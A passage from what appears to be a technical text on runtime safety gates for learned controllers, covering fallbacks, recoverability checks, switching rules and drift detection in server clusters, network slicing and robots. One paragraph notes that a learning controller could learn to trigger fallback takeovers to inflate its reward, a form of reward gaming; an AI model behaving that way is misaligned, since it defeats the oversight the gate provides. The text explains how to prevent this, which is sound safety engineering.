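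## Switching to the fallback and returning control

A fallback helps only if the gate switches to it early enough for it to keep the system within its limits. In the hypothetical server cluster, new servers take 20 seconds to start, so a gate that orders them when latency reaches the limit acts two control steps too late. Returning control to the learned controller can also go wrong, because the system may look safe only while the fallback is running it.

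### Checking that the fallback can still recover

Suppose sixteen servers are running at a load of 1,060 requests per second, and the load can rise by up to 40 in each ten-second step. The fallback orders twenty servers. The controller proposes a cut to fourteen, and the gate must check whether it can accept the cut now and still call the fallback at the next step. The table shows the latency for cuts to fourteen and fifteen if the load rises as fast as it can.

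| Time | Load | Latency after a cut to fourteen | Latency after a cut to fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,060 | 41 ms | 34 ms |
| 10 s, fallback orders twenty | 1,100 | 47 ms | 38 ms |
| 20 s | 1,140 | 54 ms | 42 ms |
| 30 s, twenty are running | 1,180 | 24 ms | 24 ms |

A check that looks one step ahead accepts fourteen servers, because the next reading is below the limit of 50 milliseconds. But nothing the gate orders at 10 seconds can start before 30 seconds, so the gate can't prevent the violation at 20 seconds unless it rejects the proposal at the start. A cut to fifteen servers leaves the fallback enough time.

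This recoverability check, like the simulating gate for the robot arm, tries the proposed action for one step and then the fallback. The gate accepts the proposal only if the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a region where the fallback can hold it. With twenty servers, that region is any load up to 1,600. For the rover in the Simplex example, a single formula for braking distance provides the same check.

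Many systems have no such formula. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learns the system's behaviour from data instead, using the Gaussian processes introduced in the previous section. The check has four steps:

1. Start from the current measurement and its known error.
2. Predict the next state under the proposed action. The prediction is a region of likely states, shaped like an ellipsoid, and not a single point.
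3. Predict the following N states in the same way, with the backup controller choosing the actions. Each prediction starts from the whole previous region, so the uncertainty carries over.
4. Accept the proposal if every region lies entirely within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set, where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise, execute the backup's action.

When the gate rejects a proposal, the backup can still recover the system because the check at the previous step established that it could. The first step has no previous check, so this guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the invariant set.

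Each check can fail with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over a run. In one test, the tolerance was 0.01% per step and a run lasted 1,000 steps, so the proven chance of a run without a violation was at least 90%. An operator who wants a strong guarantee over a long period needs a very small tolerance per step.

A gate that tested proposals by random simulation would need too many runs for this. The formula given earlier for simulated runs requires about 46,000 runs per decision for a tolerance of 0.01% at 99% confidence. (Goodall gives this number for a tolerance of 0.001%, but the formula requires about 460,000 runs at that tolerance.) Calculating the regions directly takes the same time for any tolerance.

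After training, the gated controller had no violations in any of the ten simulated tasks. In seven of them, it had the highest or joint-highest reward among the methods with no violations, although two of the rival methods used an exact model of the system. Avoiding violations greatly reduced the reward in some tasks. In one version of the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the gated controller scored 30.7 points, while a method that limits violations only on average scored 152 with a safety probability of 98%.

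The guarantee also does not cover early training, when violations occurred, because the proof applies only once the learned model is accurate. The proof further assumes that someone has supplied a backup controller and its invariant set in advance.

In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the gate rejected the learned controller's proposal at every step, so the robot's behavior depended entirely on the backup. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but its task was to hop forward. A system can therefore get a perfect safety score even if its learned controller never acts, which is why the intervention rate should be reported alongside the score.

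The number of backup steps, N, also needs tuning. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to N, but if N is small, the gate rejects proposals from which the backup could have recovered with more steps. In a cluster or network, demand is probably the harder problem, because it changes independently of the controller's actions, as a moving obstacle does. Goodall notes that the method can handle moving obstacles if their motion is known, and leaves unknown motion as an open problem.

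### What each fallback needs

The recoverability check is only as useful as the fallback it relies on. Common types of fallback differ in what they require and in what the operator gives up by using them.

| Fallback | What it needs | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action | A record whose validity range covers the current state | Some performance, because the action suited other conditions |
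| Nearest action predicted safe | Predictions for many actions, within one control step | Safety margin, because the nearest action is often close to the limit |
| Action of least predicted risk | A risk score for every candidate | Any assurance that the action is safe |
| Baseline controller for the rest of an episode | A trusted controller and a forecast of its costs | The learned controller's savings until the episode ends |
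| Blend of two policies | Actions that can be averaged | The fallback's verification, unless its weight is 100% |
| Safe stop | A harmless resting state and enough room to reach it | All progress while the system is stopped |

A safe stop suits a robot or a car better than a service, because switching off a server cluster breaks every latency limit at once. The nearest equivalent for a cluster is to freeze the current settings, which is safe only while demand stays roughly the same.

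When no candidate action passes, the glucose controller uses the one with the lowest predicted risk, even though the same estimator has just rejected it along with the rest. If all candidates score between 0.60 and 0.65, the lowest score is not a reason to trust that action. Choosing it makes sense as a late fallback, together with an alarm.

Blending the two controllers' actions avoids a sudden jump between them. The gate executes (1 − w) · proposal + w · fallback, where the weight w rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. A small change in risk therefore causes a small change in the action. This is also easier for a controller that is still learning. In the server example, at a load of 1,200, the controller proposes fourteen servers and the fallback is eighteen. A weight of 0.5 gives sixteen, which is safe, but a weight of 0.25 gives fifteen, exactly at the limit.

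The fallback's guarantee holds only if w reaches 1 while the fallback can still recover. The intermediate actions can also be worse than either policy's own action, as with the Open RAN arbiter in the previous section. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but steering halfway between the two makes it hit the obstacle.

### Choosing the nearest action predicted safe

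*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested the nearest-action fallback on network slicing, which divides one physical mobile network into virtual networks with separate service agreements. The simulated base station served video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. Every 100 milliseconds, a learned controller chose each slice's share of the bandwidth based on the slices' shares of recent traffic.

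The controller's reward gives equal weight to saving bandwidth and keeping latency low. The latency part falls along an S-shaped curve as a slice approaches its latency limit, so the controller is penalized before the slice exceeds it. The reward addresses average latency over a long period, while a separate safety layer addresses each decision.

The safety layer uses a regression model to predict the average latency that a slice's users will experience in the next 100 milliseconds, rather than the probability of a violation. Its inputs are the traffic shares, the proposed action and the latency observed after the previous action. The model consists of 100 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, a method that gives fast predictions.

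If any slice's predicted latency exceeds its limit, the layer lists every available action predicted to meet all the limits and executes the one closest to the proposal, measured by Euclidean distance between the bandwidth shares. The method assumes that similar actions use similar amounts of bandwidth.

In an invented example, the controller proposes 30% of the bandwidth for video, 10% for voice and 40% for gaming. The predicted gaming latency is 12 milliseconds, above the limit of 10. Raising the gaming share to 50% lowers the prediction to 9 milliseconds, and raising it to 60% lowers it to 6. Both shares meet the limit, so the layer chooses 50% because it is closer to the proposal. A 60% share would leave a margin of 4 milliseconds instead of 1, but the margin doesn't affect the choice once an action meets the limit.

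Predicting latency lets the operator change the limit without retraining the model. Nagib and colleagues tested this by training controllers with a gaming limit of 10 milliseconds and then running them in four kinds of conditions: the same traffic and limit, a stricter limit of 5 milliseconds, different traffic, and both changes together. The gaming traffic came from recordings of two real games. Each test lasted 10,000 steps, during which the controllers kept learning.

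SafeSlice was compared with the same learning method without a safety layer and with SAC-Lagrangian, which learns to balance reward against a constraint. Relative to these baselines, it reduced average latency by up to 83.23%, violations in individual decisions by up to 93.24%, and bandwidth use by up to 22.13%. Each figure is a maximum, so an operator shouldn't expect all three reductions together.

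The comparison with the controller alone, without the safety layer, is the most informative because both systems had the same reward. The controller alone used the least bandwidth but exceeded the long-term latency limit in all four kinds of conditions, so the latency penalty in its reward was not enough to keep it within the limit. SAC-Lagrangian kept violations low only when conditions resembled those in training. SafeSlice used slightly less bandwidth than SAC-Lagrangian but more than the controller alone.

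SafeSlice had more violations when the latency limit became stricter, which Nagib and colleagues suggest is because prediction errors matter more at a low limit. The model's root-mean-square error was 4.42 milliseconds, almost as large as the stricter limit of 5 milliseconds. If errors followed a bell curve with this spread at all latencies, 95% confidence of meeting the limit would require a predicted latency at least 7.3 milliseconds below it. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, only actions with predictions below 2.7 milliseconds would pass, and with a limit of 5, none would.

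The error near the limit is probably smaller than this, because 4.42 is an average over latencies of up to 50 milliseconds. Nagib and colleagues also report that their results were very close to those with a perfect predictor. Still, choosing the nearest passing action moves the system towards the limit, where a small error can cause a violation. An operator should measure the error there and subtract a margin from the limit.

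The published algorithm does not specify what to do when no action passes. This could happen in an overload or if the operator adds a wide margin, so the nearest-action rule needs its own fallback.

The list of passing actions must also account for every constraint. In the OnSlicing tests described next, one version simply scaled requests down when they exceeded the network's capacity, and its average violation rate was 3.66%. There were no violations when the system also considered how each change would affect performance.

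### Handing over for the rest of the day

Some agreements limit the total shortfall in performance over a period, not the shortfall at each step. *OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) presents an early system for this kind of constraint. Each network slice has a learned controller that sets its radio bandwidth, network route, computing power and memory every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The shortfall is measured relative to the required performance, so a video service that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a shortfall of 0.33. The average over the day must not exceed 0.05, so the daily total must not exceed 4.8.

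A rule-based baseline controller takes over for the rest of the day when

cost so far + baseline's expected remaining cost + margin ≥ budget.

A neural network trained on earlier runs predicts the baseline's remaining cost as a mean and a standard deviation. The margin is a chosen multiple of the standard deviation.

The rule needs a margin. Suppose the budget is 10, the controller has used 6, and the baseline would be expected to use another 3.5 if it took over now. The total is 9.5, so without a margin the controller continues. Its next step uses 1, bringing the amount used to 7. With one fewer step left, the baseline would still be expected to use 3.4. The total is now 10.4, so even an immediate switch would be expected to exceed the day's budget.

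The rule without a margin tests whether the baseline can recover now, but it should test whether the baseline can still recover after one more step by the controller. The operator can correct this by including a high estimate of that step's cost. The sum is then 6 + 1 + 3.4 = 10.4, so the baseline takes over immediately and the expected total is 9.5.

The margin in OnSlicing may have the same effect, but it is based on how much the baseline's cost varies. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a multiple of 2, the total in the example becomes 10.1 and the baseline takes over in time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the total becomes 9.7 and the controller continues. When the baseline is very predictable, the margin therefore leaves almost no allowance for a high-cost step by the controller. Reserving the maximum possible step cost of 1 would use more than a fifth of OnSlicing's daily budget,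 so reserving a high percentile of past step costs seems more practical.

Liu and colleagues tested OnSlicing on a small, real mobile network with smartphones running augmented reality, video streaming and remote control. They based demand on recorded traffic from an Italian operator and compressed each 15-minute interval into about five seconds. They compared several switching rules while the controllers were learning.

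| Switching rule | Average resource use | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the baseline's remaining cost | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switch only after the budget is exceeded | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switch | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| Predict the remaining cost with large random errors | 52.91% | 1.03% |

Predicting the remaining cost reduced violations by about four fifths compared with waiting until the budget was gone, and it didn't increase resource use. In the last row, where the estimates had random errors, the system saved no resources compared with the baseline alone, which used 52.18%, and violations were three times as common as with no prediction.

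After learning finished, OnSlicing used 20.19% of the resources on average and had no violations. Some of this success came from first training the controllers to imitate the baseline, so they didn't begin with random actions.

Switching to the baseline early in the day can raise resource use for many hours. In one example, a sudden drop in video performance at the twelfth interval triggered the switch, and resource use rose from about 20% to about 35%. The baseline then had control for roughly seven eighths of the day. The switch also came slightly late, which Liu and colleagues attribute to conditions that were new to the cost predictor.

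Nagib and colleagues object that the baseline in OnSlicing relies on a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings and is too slow for real-time use. That delay is a serious problem when the controller decides every 100 milliseconds but a minor one when it decides every 15 minutes, so the length of the control step limits which fallback an operator can choose.

### Preventing rapid alternation

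OnSlicing avoids frequent switching by keeping the baseline in control until the next day. A gate that returns control sooner may alternate between the fallback and the learned controller. The fallback lowers the risk, the gate returns control, the learned controller raises the risk again, and the gate intervenes at the next step.

In the server cluster, this can prevent the fallback from working at all. Suppose the load alternates between 1,100 and 1,130 every ten seconds. The controller always proposes fourteen servers, which are safe up to a load of 1,120, and the fallback is sixteen. A gate that checks only the current load against this limit orders two extra servers at 1,130. Ten seconds later it accepts fourteen again and cancels the order. Because servers take 20 seconds to start, the extra two never run, and latency is about 52 milliseconds at every other reading.

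Separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback help here. The gate could switch to the fallback when the load rises above 1,120 and return control only when it falls below 1,060. Sixteen servers then keep running while the load varies between 1,100 and 1,130, and latency stays at or below 34 milliseconds. With a risk score, the gate might intervene above 0.025 and return control below 0.010. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the usual noise in the score.

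The gate must base its decision to return control on the risk score of the controller's current proposal. The fallback's action will often be low-risk, but its score does not indicate what will happen once the controller takes over again. The controller should therefore keep making proposals while the fallback runs, and the gate should keep scoring them.

A minimum hold time keeps the fallback in control long enough for its actions to take effect. For the cluster, it should be at least the two steps a server needs to start, plus one reading to confirm the result. A longer hold reduces performance. The hold should apply only to the fallback, because a minimum time for the learned controller would stop the gate from intervening when danger rises again.

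Rate limits should also be asymmetric, applying only to returns to the learned controller. An operator could allow three returns per hour, after which the fallback stays in control and someone investigates. Limiting switches to the fallback would be dangerous because the gate might reach the limit just before a real emergency.

The gate can also return control gradually. In the cluster, it could first let the controller deviate from the fallback by one server, then by two, and remove the restriction after several safe readings. Reducing the weight w in a blend works similarly, provided the intermediate actions are safe. At each stage, the gate can check whether the controller still behaves badly before returning full control.

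Switching back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback is less dangerous when the recoverability check is correct. Goodall's shield repeats its check at every step and has no hold time, and its safety proof doesn't need one. For a cluster, the check would have to account for servers that are still starting and orders that the next action would cancel. Even then, frequent switching could waste energy and wear out equipment.

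### When the first fallback is unavailable

A single fallback isn't enough if it can fail or if its conditions don't hold. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use an ordered list. A learned model ranks up to 16 candidate actions, and a separate set of fixed rules removes those that would break a constraint. If none remains, the robot tries these options in order:

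1. Stop with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
2. Reverse to the most recent state in which at least one action was allowed.
3. Search again with more candidates and a shorter time horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control, and save the observations for later analysis.

Stopping comes first because it gives the robot time for the slower options. To keep stopping available, one of the fixed rules requires that the robot can still brake safely after executing the next part of any action, which is another recoverability check. The learned model can't override the rules, even when its confidence is high.

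The tests covered 600 simulated episodes for each version of the system, in which a robot arm carried out long tasks.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check, one step ahead | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full set of rules, including braking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full set of rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

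Collisions fell from 11% to 4% with the full rules, which suggests that looking beyond the next step matters. But the full rules include several other checks, so the braking rule may not account for the whole drop. The robot also got stuck more often under these rules. Adding the learned ranking reversed this, probably because the robot chose better among the allowed actions and needed the fallback less.

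Collisions occurred in 3% of episodes, so passing the rules doesn't guarantee physical safety. Zhong and colleagues point out that a permitted action can be dangerous if the sensors miss an object, the load is unexpected, or a person steps into the robot's path. The researchers work for a robotics company and tested the complete system only in simulation.

The gate may also need a fallback for its slow parts. The learned ranking typically took 590 milliseconds on the robot's computer, while the fixed rules took 14. The robot therefore doesn't wait for the ranking. If the latest ranking is too old, the robot executes the usual proposal, as long as that proposal passes the rules. Running the model on a nearby server reduced the typical ranking time to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of decisions missed a 300-millisecond deadline.

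A cluster needs a different order of fallbacks because it can't stop safely. It might first use a stored setting that is valid for the current load, then the previous setting if it passes a fresh check, then every available server. If that isn't enough, it could reject some new requests and alert an operator. The gate should determine which options are available before it needs one, because trying them in turn could take longer than the control step.

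### Limiting and undoing actions in a cluster

Small actions leave the fallback more time to recover the system. In the first example of this section, the fallback could recover from a cut from sixteen servers to fifteen, but not from a cut to fourteen. A rule that the controller may remove only one server per step would have blocked the cut to fourteen without any prediction.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies such action budgets to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. A planner, which can be a set of rules or a large language model, looks for the cause of slow responses and proposes one of four actions: adding one copy of a service, adding at most 0.1 of a processor core, moving one copy off an overloaded machine, or returning to an earlier software version.

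A separate program checks the proposal against its budget and a list of protected services. If the planner's stated confidence is too low, a person must approve the action. Just before execution, the program also checks whether the cluster has spare capacity and whether too many repairs are already in progress. It suppresses duplicate plans for the same service, which reduces the risk of alternation.

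For the two actions that add capacity, ARBITER saves the previous settings and watches the service afterwards. If copies of the service stop being ready to receive requests for longer than a set grace period, ARBITER restores the saved settings. The other two actions have no such monitor.

This kind of rollback is useful, but a readiness check doesn't test the latency limit, so a service can pass it and still be far too slow. Like any stored action, the saved settings may also no longer suit the current load, so a rollback should pass the same check as any other fallback.

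On a test cluster with four machines, the rule-based planner chose to restore the earlier software version in all ten runs with a faulty update. Kubernetes' standard scaling tool either added copies of the faulty version or did nothing. The safety checks also rejected one of 78 recorded proposals from language models, a request for three extra copies when the budget allowed one. In all the tests, plans needed approval before execution, and a test program automatically approved those that passed the checks. The tests are therefore evidence for the checks and the choice of repair, but they don't show how the system would perform with full autonomy.

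### What a learning controller should record

A controller that keeps learning needs a record of when the gate overruled it. The log should therefore contain the proposed action, the executed action, the reason for the rejection and which fallback ran. The algorithm in SafeSlice updates the controller after each executed action but doesn't specify whether it credits the proposed action or the executed one.

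Like the risk estimator, a model of how the system behaves should learn from the executed action. Goodall stores this action with the reward and the next state, and uses these records to train the model behind the recoverability check. Goodall then trains the controller on simulated runs inside that model, without the gate. A simulated run ends if it becomes unsafe and earns no further reward, so the controller can learn from its mistakes without executing them on the real system.

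Despite this, the learning curves show that the controller still broke constraints at the end of training when it ran without the gate. An operator therefore can't assume that a controller no longer needs its gate just because the gated system hasn't broken any constraints.

OnSlicing uses a learning method that needs data from the controller's own actions, so Liu and colleagues discard the part of the day that the baseline handled. Because the reward is the negative of resource use, discarding that part makes an interrupted day look much better than a complete one, and the controller could learn to cause interruptions. For example, a hypothetical controller that uses 0.2 units per step would receive a total reward of −19.2 over a full day of 96 steps, but only −2.4 if the baseline took over after 12 steps and the record ended there.

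To avoid this, OnSlicing estimates the reward that the controller would have earned between the switch and the end of the day. In the example, this estimate adds about −16.8 and removes the false advantage. A separate penalty for the rejected proposal, as in Neural Simplex, would discourage the controller from making it again, though the penalty should be smaller when the rejection comes from a learned estimator than when it comes from a proved check.

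## Keeping the gate valid when conditions change

The risk estimator, the threshold and the stored actions are all based on past data. When the running system stops resembling that data, the gate keeps scoring proposals, and its scores may still look normal. The operator needs signals that reveal the change and a response that works even before anyone knows the cause.

### What each kind of change breaks

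Four kinds of change matter, and each damages a different part of the gate. The examples in the table use the invented server cluster.

| Change | Example | What it breaks | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The load reaches 1,900, but the training log ends at 1,400 | The estimator's scores and their calibration | Validity ranges calculated from the latency formula |
| A changed relation between action and outcome | An update slows each server from 100 to 90 requests per second | The estimator, the validity ranges and the clean records of stored actions | The measurements |
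| A change caused by the gate's own interventions | Few cuts in the number of servers get through, so the log has few of their outcomes | New data for training and calibration | The latency formula |
| Faulty telemetry | The latency sensor keeps repeating an old value | Every component that uses the reading | The cluster itself |

A surge in demand is the easiest change to notice because the input is out of range. After the software update, the load and the number of servers look normal, and only the resulting latency differs.

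Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learned policy can itself lead a system into states that its training didn't cover. A gate can do the same by replacing actions. It can also distort the comparison between predictions and outcomes. If a monitor compares the risk score of a rejected proposal with the outcome of its replacement, every successful intervention looks like a false alarm. A system that recalibrates on these errors will lower the scores until the gate lets dangerous proposals through. The monitor therefore has to use the executed action, as the training rows do.

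A change may also affect only part of the traffic. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, treat this as a separate type of drift, called subgroup drift. Suppose the violation rate of a service that receives 5% of the requests rises from 1% to 21%. The rate for the whole cluster rises only from 1% to 2%, which an operator could easily mistake for chance. Monitoring each important service separately avoids this.

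### Why the score can be low in an unseen state

A trained model returns a score for any input, including inputs far from its training data. Training only pushes the scores towards the right values where there are examples, so elsewhere the score depends on the form of the model.

A model made of decision trees, like the latency predictor in SafeSlice, splits its inputs at values that occurred in training. If the highest load in the training log is 1,400 requests per second, every higher load falls into the same branch as 1,400. With twenty servers, each receives 70 requests per second at that load, and latency is 33 milliseconds, which the model has learned is safe. At 1,900, each server receives 95 and latency is 200 milliseconds, four times the limit, but the model still makes the same prediction as for 1,400.

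Neural networks have no such fixed edge and may extrapolate a trend in the wrong direction. For example, if operators always kept many spare servers running on the busiest days, the log contains fewer violations at the highest loads, and the predicted risk may keep falling as load rises further. Violations are also rare, so a model that finds nothing informative in an input tends to predict a risk near the average, which may be only 0.1%.

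Good calibration doesn't rule this out, because it describes averages over cases like those in the held-out data. If that data comes from the same log, it has the same gap above 1,400. Rotman and colleagues note that the usual guarantees about a model's performance on new data apply only when that data comes from the training distribution.

### Novelty and disagreement

A one-class support vector machine detects unfamiliar inputs by drawing a boundary around most of the training data and classifying everything outside it as new. Another method compares a window of recent inputs with a reference window from normal operation. Lamaakal and colleagues do this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which applies a mathematical transformation to each input and measures the distance between the two windows' averages. A window comparison can detect that ordinary readings have become too frequent. For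 example, a load of 1,300 is normal at noon but not all night.

Novelty detectors respond to the surge in the table, but they respond to the slower servers only if latency is among their inputs. The power distribution study showed that they also can't distinguish harmful new conditions from harmless ones.

That study instead used disagreement within an ensemble of models, which is a more selective signal. If models trained from different random starting values still agree in an unfamiliar state, the gate can keep using the controller.

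But models can agree and still be wrong. Five tree models trained on the log that ends at 1,400 would all return low scores at 1,900, because each keeps its prediction constant beyond the range of its training data. They would also agree after the software update.

### The 2020 study on video streaming

Rotman and colleagues compared three of these signals in an early study of when to switch from a learned network controller to a simple rule. The task was video streaming, in which a player downloads a film in segments of about four seconds and chooses a picture quality for each one. The learned controller was Pensieve, and the fallback was a rule based on how much video the player had buffered. The score rewarded high quality and penalized pauses and jumps in quality.

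The novelty signal used the average and spread of the last ten download speeds. A one-class support vector machine received these values for the five most recent steps, and the player switched to the fallback after three results in a row outside the boundary. For artificial networks with very irregular speeds, the researchers had to use 30 steps instead of five.

The two other signals each measured disagreement within an ensemble of five. The first compared the action probabilities of five controllers that differed only in the random values at the start of training. The second compared five models' predictions of a single controller's future reward. Both methods discarded the two outputs farthest from the average and measured the disagreement among the remaining three. The player switched when the variance of this disagreement over the last five steps stayed above a threshold for several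 steps.

The researchers used six sets of network speeds. Two were recordings, from 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium, and four were drawn from probability distributions. They trained on each set and tested on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. They tuned the two ensembles to score the same as the novelty detector in matched conditions, so that any difference in mismatched conditions came from the signal rather than a more cautious threshold.

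In matched conditions, Pensieve without a gate scored best, the three gated versions came next, and the simple rule was last. The gated versions scored lower than Pensieve because they raised false alarms when nothing had changed. In mismatched conditions, the simple rule usually beat Pensieve, which sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random.

All three signals improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst result across the 30 pairs. The novelty detector had the best average and the best worst case, and the reward models had the best single result. Disagreement between controllers did much worse, averaging below random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five controllers had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be set so high that it missed real shifts. An operator who builds an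 ensemble should therefore have its members predict the same quantity for the same controller.

The novelty detector may have led partly because the simple rule was better in most mismatched pairs, which favored the signal that triggered a switch most readily. Only two of the 30 pairs had a real network on both sides, and the test measured quality scores, which can be low without any constraint being broken. Each decision took 0.5 milliseconds with the novelty detector and 3 to 4 with the ensembles, so computing time was no obstacle. Training took less than eight seconds for the detector, about four hours for each reward model and eight hours for each controller.

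### Comparing predictions with outcomes

To detect a change in how actions affect outcomes, the gate has to compare its predictions with what happened. It is better to compare a measured quantity such as latency than the violations themselves, because latency gives an informative error at every step. A rise in the violation rate from 1% to 4% takes many steps to distinguish from chance.

Let e be the relative error, so that e = 0.25 means latency was 25% higher than predicted. Single errors are noisy, so the gate keeps an exponentially weighted average,

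E(n) = b · E(n − 1) + (1 − b) · e(n),

where the smoothing factor b lies between 0 and 1, and a larger b gives the past more weight. Suppose E starts at zero and conditions then change so that every error equals m. After one step E is m(1 − b), after two it is m(1 − b²), and after n steps it is m(1 − bⁿ). It reaches the alarm level h when bⁿ has fallen to 1 − h/m. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

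n = ln(1 − h/m) / ln(b), rounded up to a whole step.

With h = 0.2, the delays in the cluster, which takes a step every ten seconds, are as follows.

| Constant error m | Delay with b = 0.9 | Delay with b = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 steps (50 s) | 17 steps (170 s) |
| 0.25 | 16 steps (160 s) | 53 steps (530 s) |
| 0.21 | 29 steps (290 s) | 100 steps (1,000 s) |
| 0.20 or less | No alarm | No alarm |

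The delay grows quickly as the error approaches the alarm level, and even a persistent error at or below that level never causes an alarm. The formula leaves out two other delays. If the estimator predicts two steps ahead, each error arrives one step later, which raises the delay from 50 seconds to 60. New servers then take another 20 seconds to start.

The comparison can still give a warning before any violation. Suppose the software update takes effect at night, when sixteen servers handle a load of 800. The model predicts 20 milliseconds and the cluster delivers 25. The error is 0.25, but 25 milliseconds is only half the limit. With b = 0.9, the alarm comes after 160 seconds, probably hours before the morning load would cause violations.

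More smoothing reduces false alarms. If errors are independent from step to step, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 − b)/(1 + b)) times that of a single error, or about 0.23 times with b = 0.9 and 0.12 times with b = 0.97. Suppose single errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The alarm level is then 2.9 of the average's standard deviations above its normal value with b = 0.9, and 5.4 with b = 0.97. If the average follows a bell curve, the fast average (b = 0.9) would exceed the alarm level in about 16 of the 8,640 steps in a day, and the slow one (b = 0.97) almost never would. An operator can run both averages, with a higher alarm level for the fast one, so that large errors cause an alarm quickly and small ones eventually do.

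### A threshold that tightens with conditions

An alarm is only useful if something follows from it. The mildest response is to keep the controller in charge but apply a stricter threshold. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calculates a new threshold at every step of a simulated drive:

threshold = (remaining safety budget / remaining steps) · caution factor.

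The budget limits the drive's total safety cost, which rises as the car gets too close to others. The caution factor is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the next action's safety cost would exceed the threshold, the car takes the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

In an invented example, a car has a budget of 10 for 100 steps, so its threshold in light traffic starts at 0.10. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the threshold falls to 2/50, or 0.04, and a caution factor of 0.5 halves it to 0.02. If the car has used only 1 by then, the threshold rises to 0.18. With half the budget left at the last step, the threshold would be 5, fifty times its starting value. The total would still be within the budget, but the gate could allow a very dangerous action. An operator who uses this rule for a daily budget should add a fixed upper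 limit, or the gate may allow such actions late on quiet days.

The guarantee assumes that the cost estimate is accurate and that some fallback meets the threshold in every state. The second assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the budget runs out, because the threshold approaches zero. A threshold below the fallback's own risk is also counterproductive, as the earlier cost calculation showed.

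Tomashevskiy tested the method on merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, each with four levels of change in traffic. The average collision rate was 0.0822 for the controller without a gate and 0.0069 with it, a 91.6% reduction. The reduction was smallest at the intersection (83.8%) and largest on the racetrack (96.3%). Because the only baseline had no gate, the results show that filtering actions prevents collisions, but not that an adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one.

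A stricter threshold still relies on accurate risk scores. If the estimator returns 0.001 for a state absent from its training data, the proposed action passes a threshold of 0.02 just as it passed one of 0.10.

### Suspending risky actions outside the training range

A guard avoids this weakness because it doesn't use the score. It checks a simple measurement and suspends a whole class of actions when that measurement leaves the range of the training data. In the cluster, it could forbid removing servers whenever the load is above 1,400.

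Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, compare a guard from their earlier work with a slower form of adaptation. A learned controller switches off cells in a simulated mobile network to save energy, while a second shifts users between the remaining cells. On average, at most 5% of users may lose coverage or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. The guard stops the controller from switching off cells when total traffic exceeds a chosen percentile of the training traffic.

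In the slower method, the controller receives an extra input that sets how much weight it gives to service quality relative to energy. After each simulated day, the system multiplies this weight by exp(0.5 · (measured − target)/target) and leaves the controller's neural network unchanged. If 10% of users had poor service and the target is 5%, the weight rises by 65%.

The researchers trained the controllers with 100 users and then added more. The table shows the share of users with poor service.

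| Method | 125 users | 150 users |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 15.8% | 32.8% |
| Weight adjusted from measurements | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Traffic guard | 9.2% | 24.3% |

The guard did best, but it ran with the controller from the earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Every method missed the 5% target by a wide margin, as did the network with all its cells on. Once demand exceeds capacity, choosing which cells to switch off can't restore the service. The guard only prevents the controller from making the shortage worse, and the operator still has to add capacity or turn some traffic away.

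The guard acts as soon as traffic crosses the limit. The adjusted weight took 18 to 19 simulated days to settle after a change in load, which Ko and colleagues compare to about three weeks in a real network. But adjusting the weight can handle a change that the guard would miss. When the researchers replaced the second controller with one from a separate training run, traffic stayed the same but switching off a cell had a different effect. With a fixed weight, 10 of 20 such pairs broke the service limit, whereas all 20 came within half a percentage point of the target with the adjusted weight. Three were very slightly above the limit, and lowering the target from 5% to 4.8% brought all 20 below it.

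The adjusted weight also helps when conditions become easier. With only 50 users, it saved 46.9% of the energy and still met the service limit, compared with savings of 42.4% for the fixed weight. A guard that only suspends actions can't provide these additional savings.

The percentile determines how often the guard intervenes unnecessarily. At the 99th percentile, it would be active in about 1% of ordinary steps, or 86 steps a day in the cluster. This does little harm if the delayed action can usually wait, as removing a server can.

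### Bounding current risk with a few fresh labels

Detectors show that something has changed, but not whether the system is still safe enough. The held-out bounds used earlier to set the threshold can't settle this, because they assume that new cases resemble the old ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* instead measures the risk in recent data. Its system, Drift2Act, takes a window of the latest steps, draws some of them at random, and obtains the correct answers for those, called labels. It then calculates

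upper bound = share of errors among the labelled steps + margin.

The margin shrinks as the number of labels grows. If the bound is below the tolerated risk, the system continues and makes at most corrections that take few resources. If the bound is above the tolerated risk, the system stops relying on its own predictions, hands cases to a fallback such as a human reviewer, and schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining.

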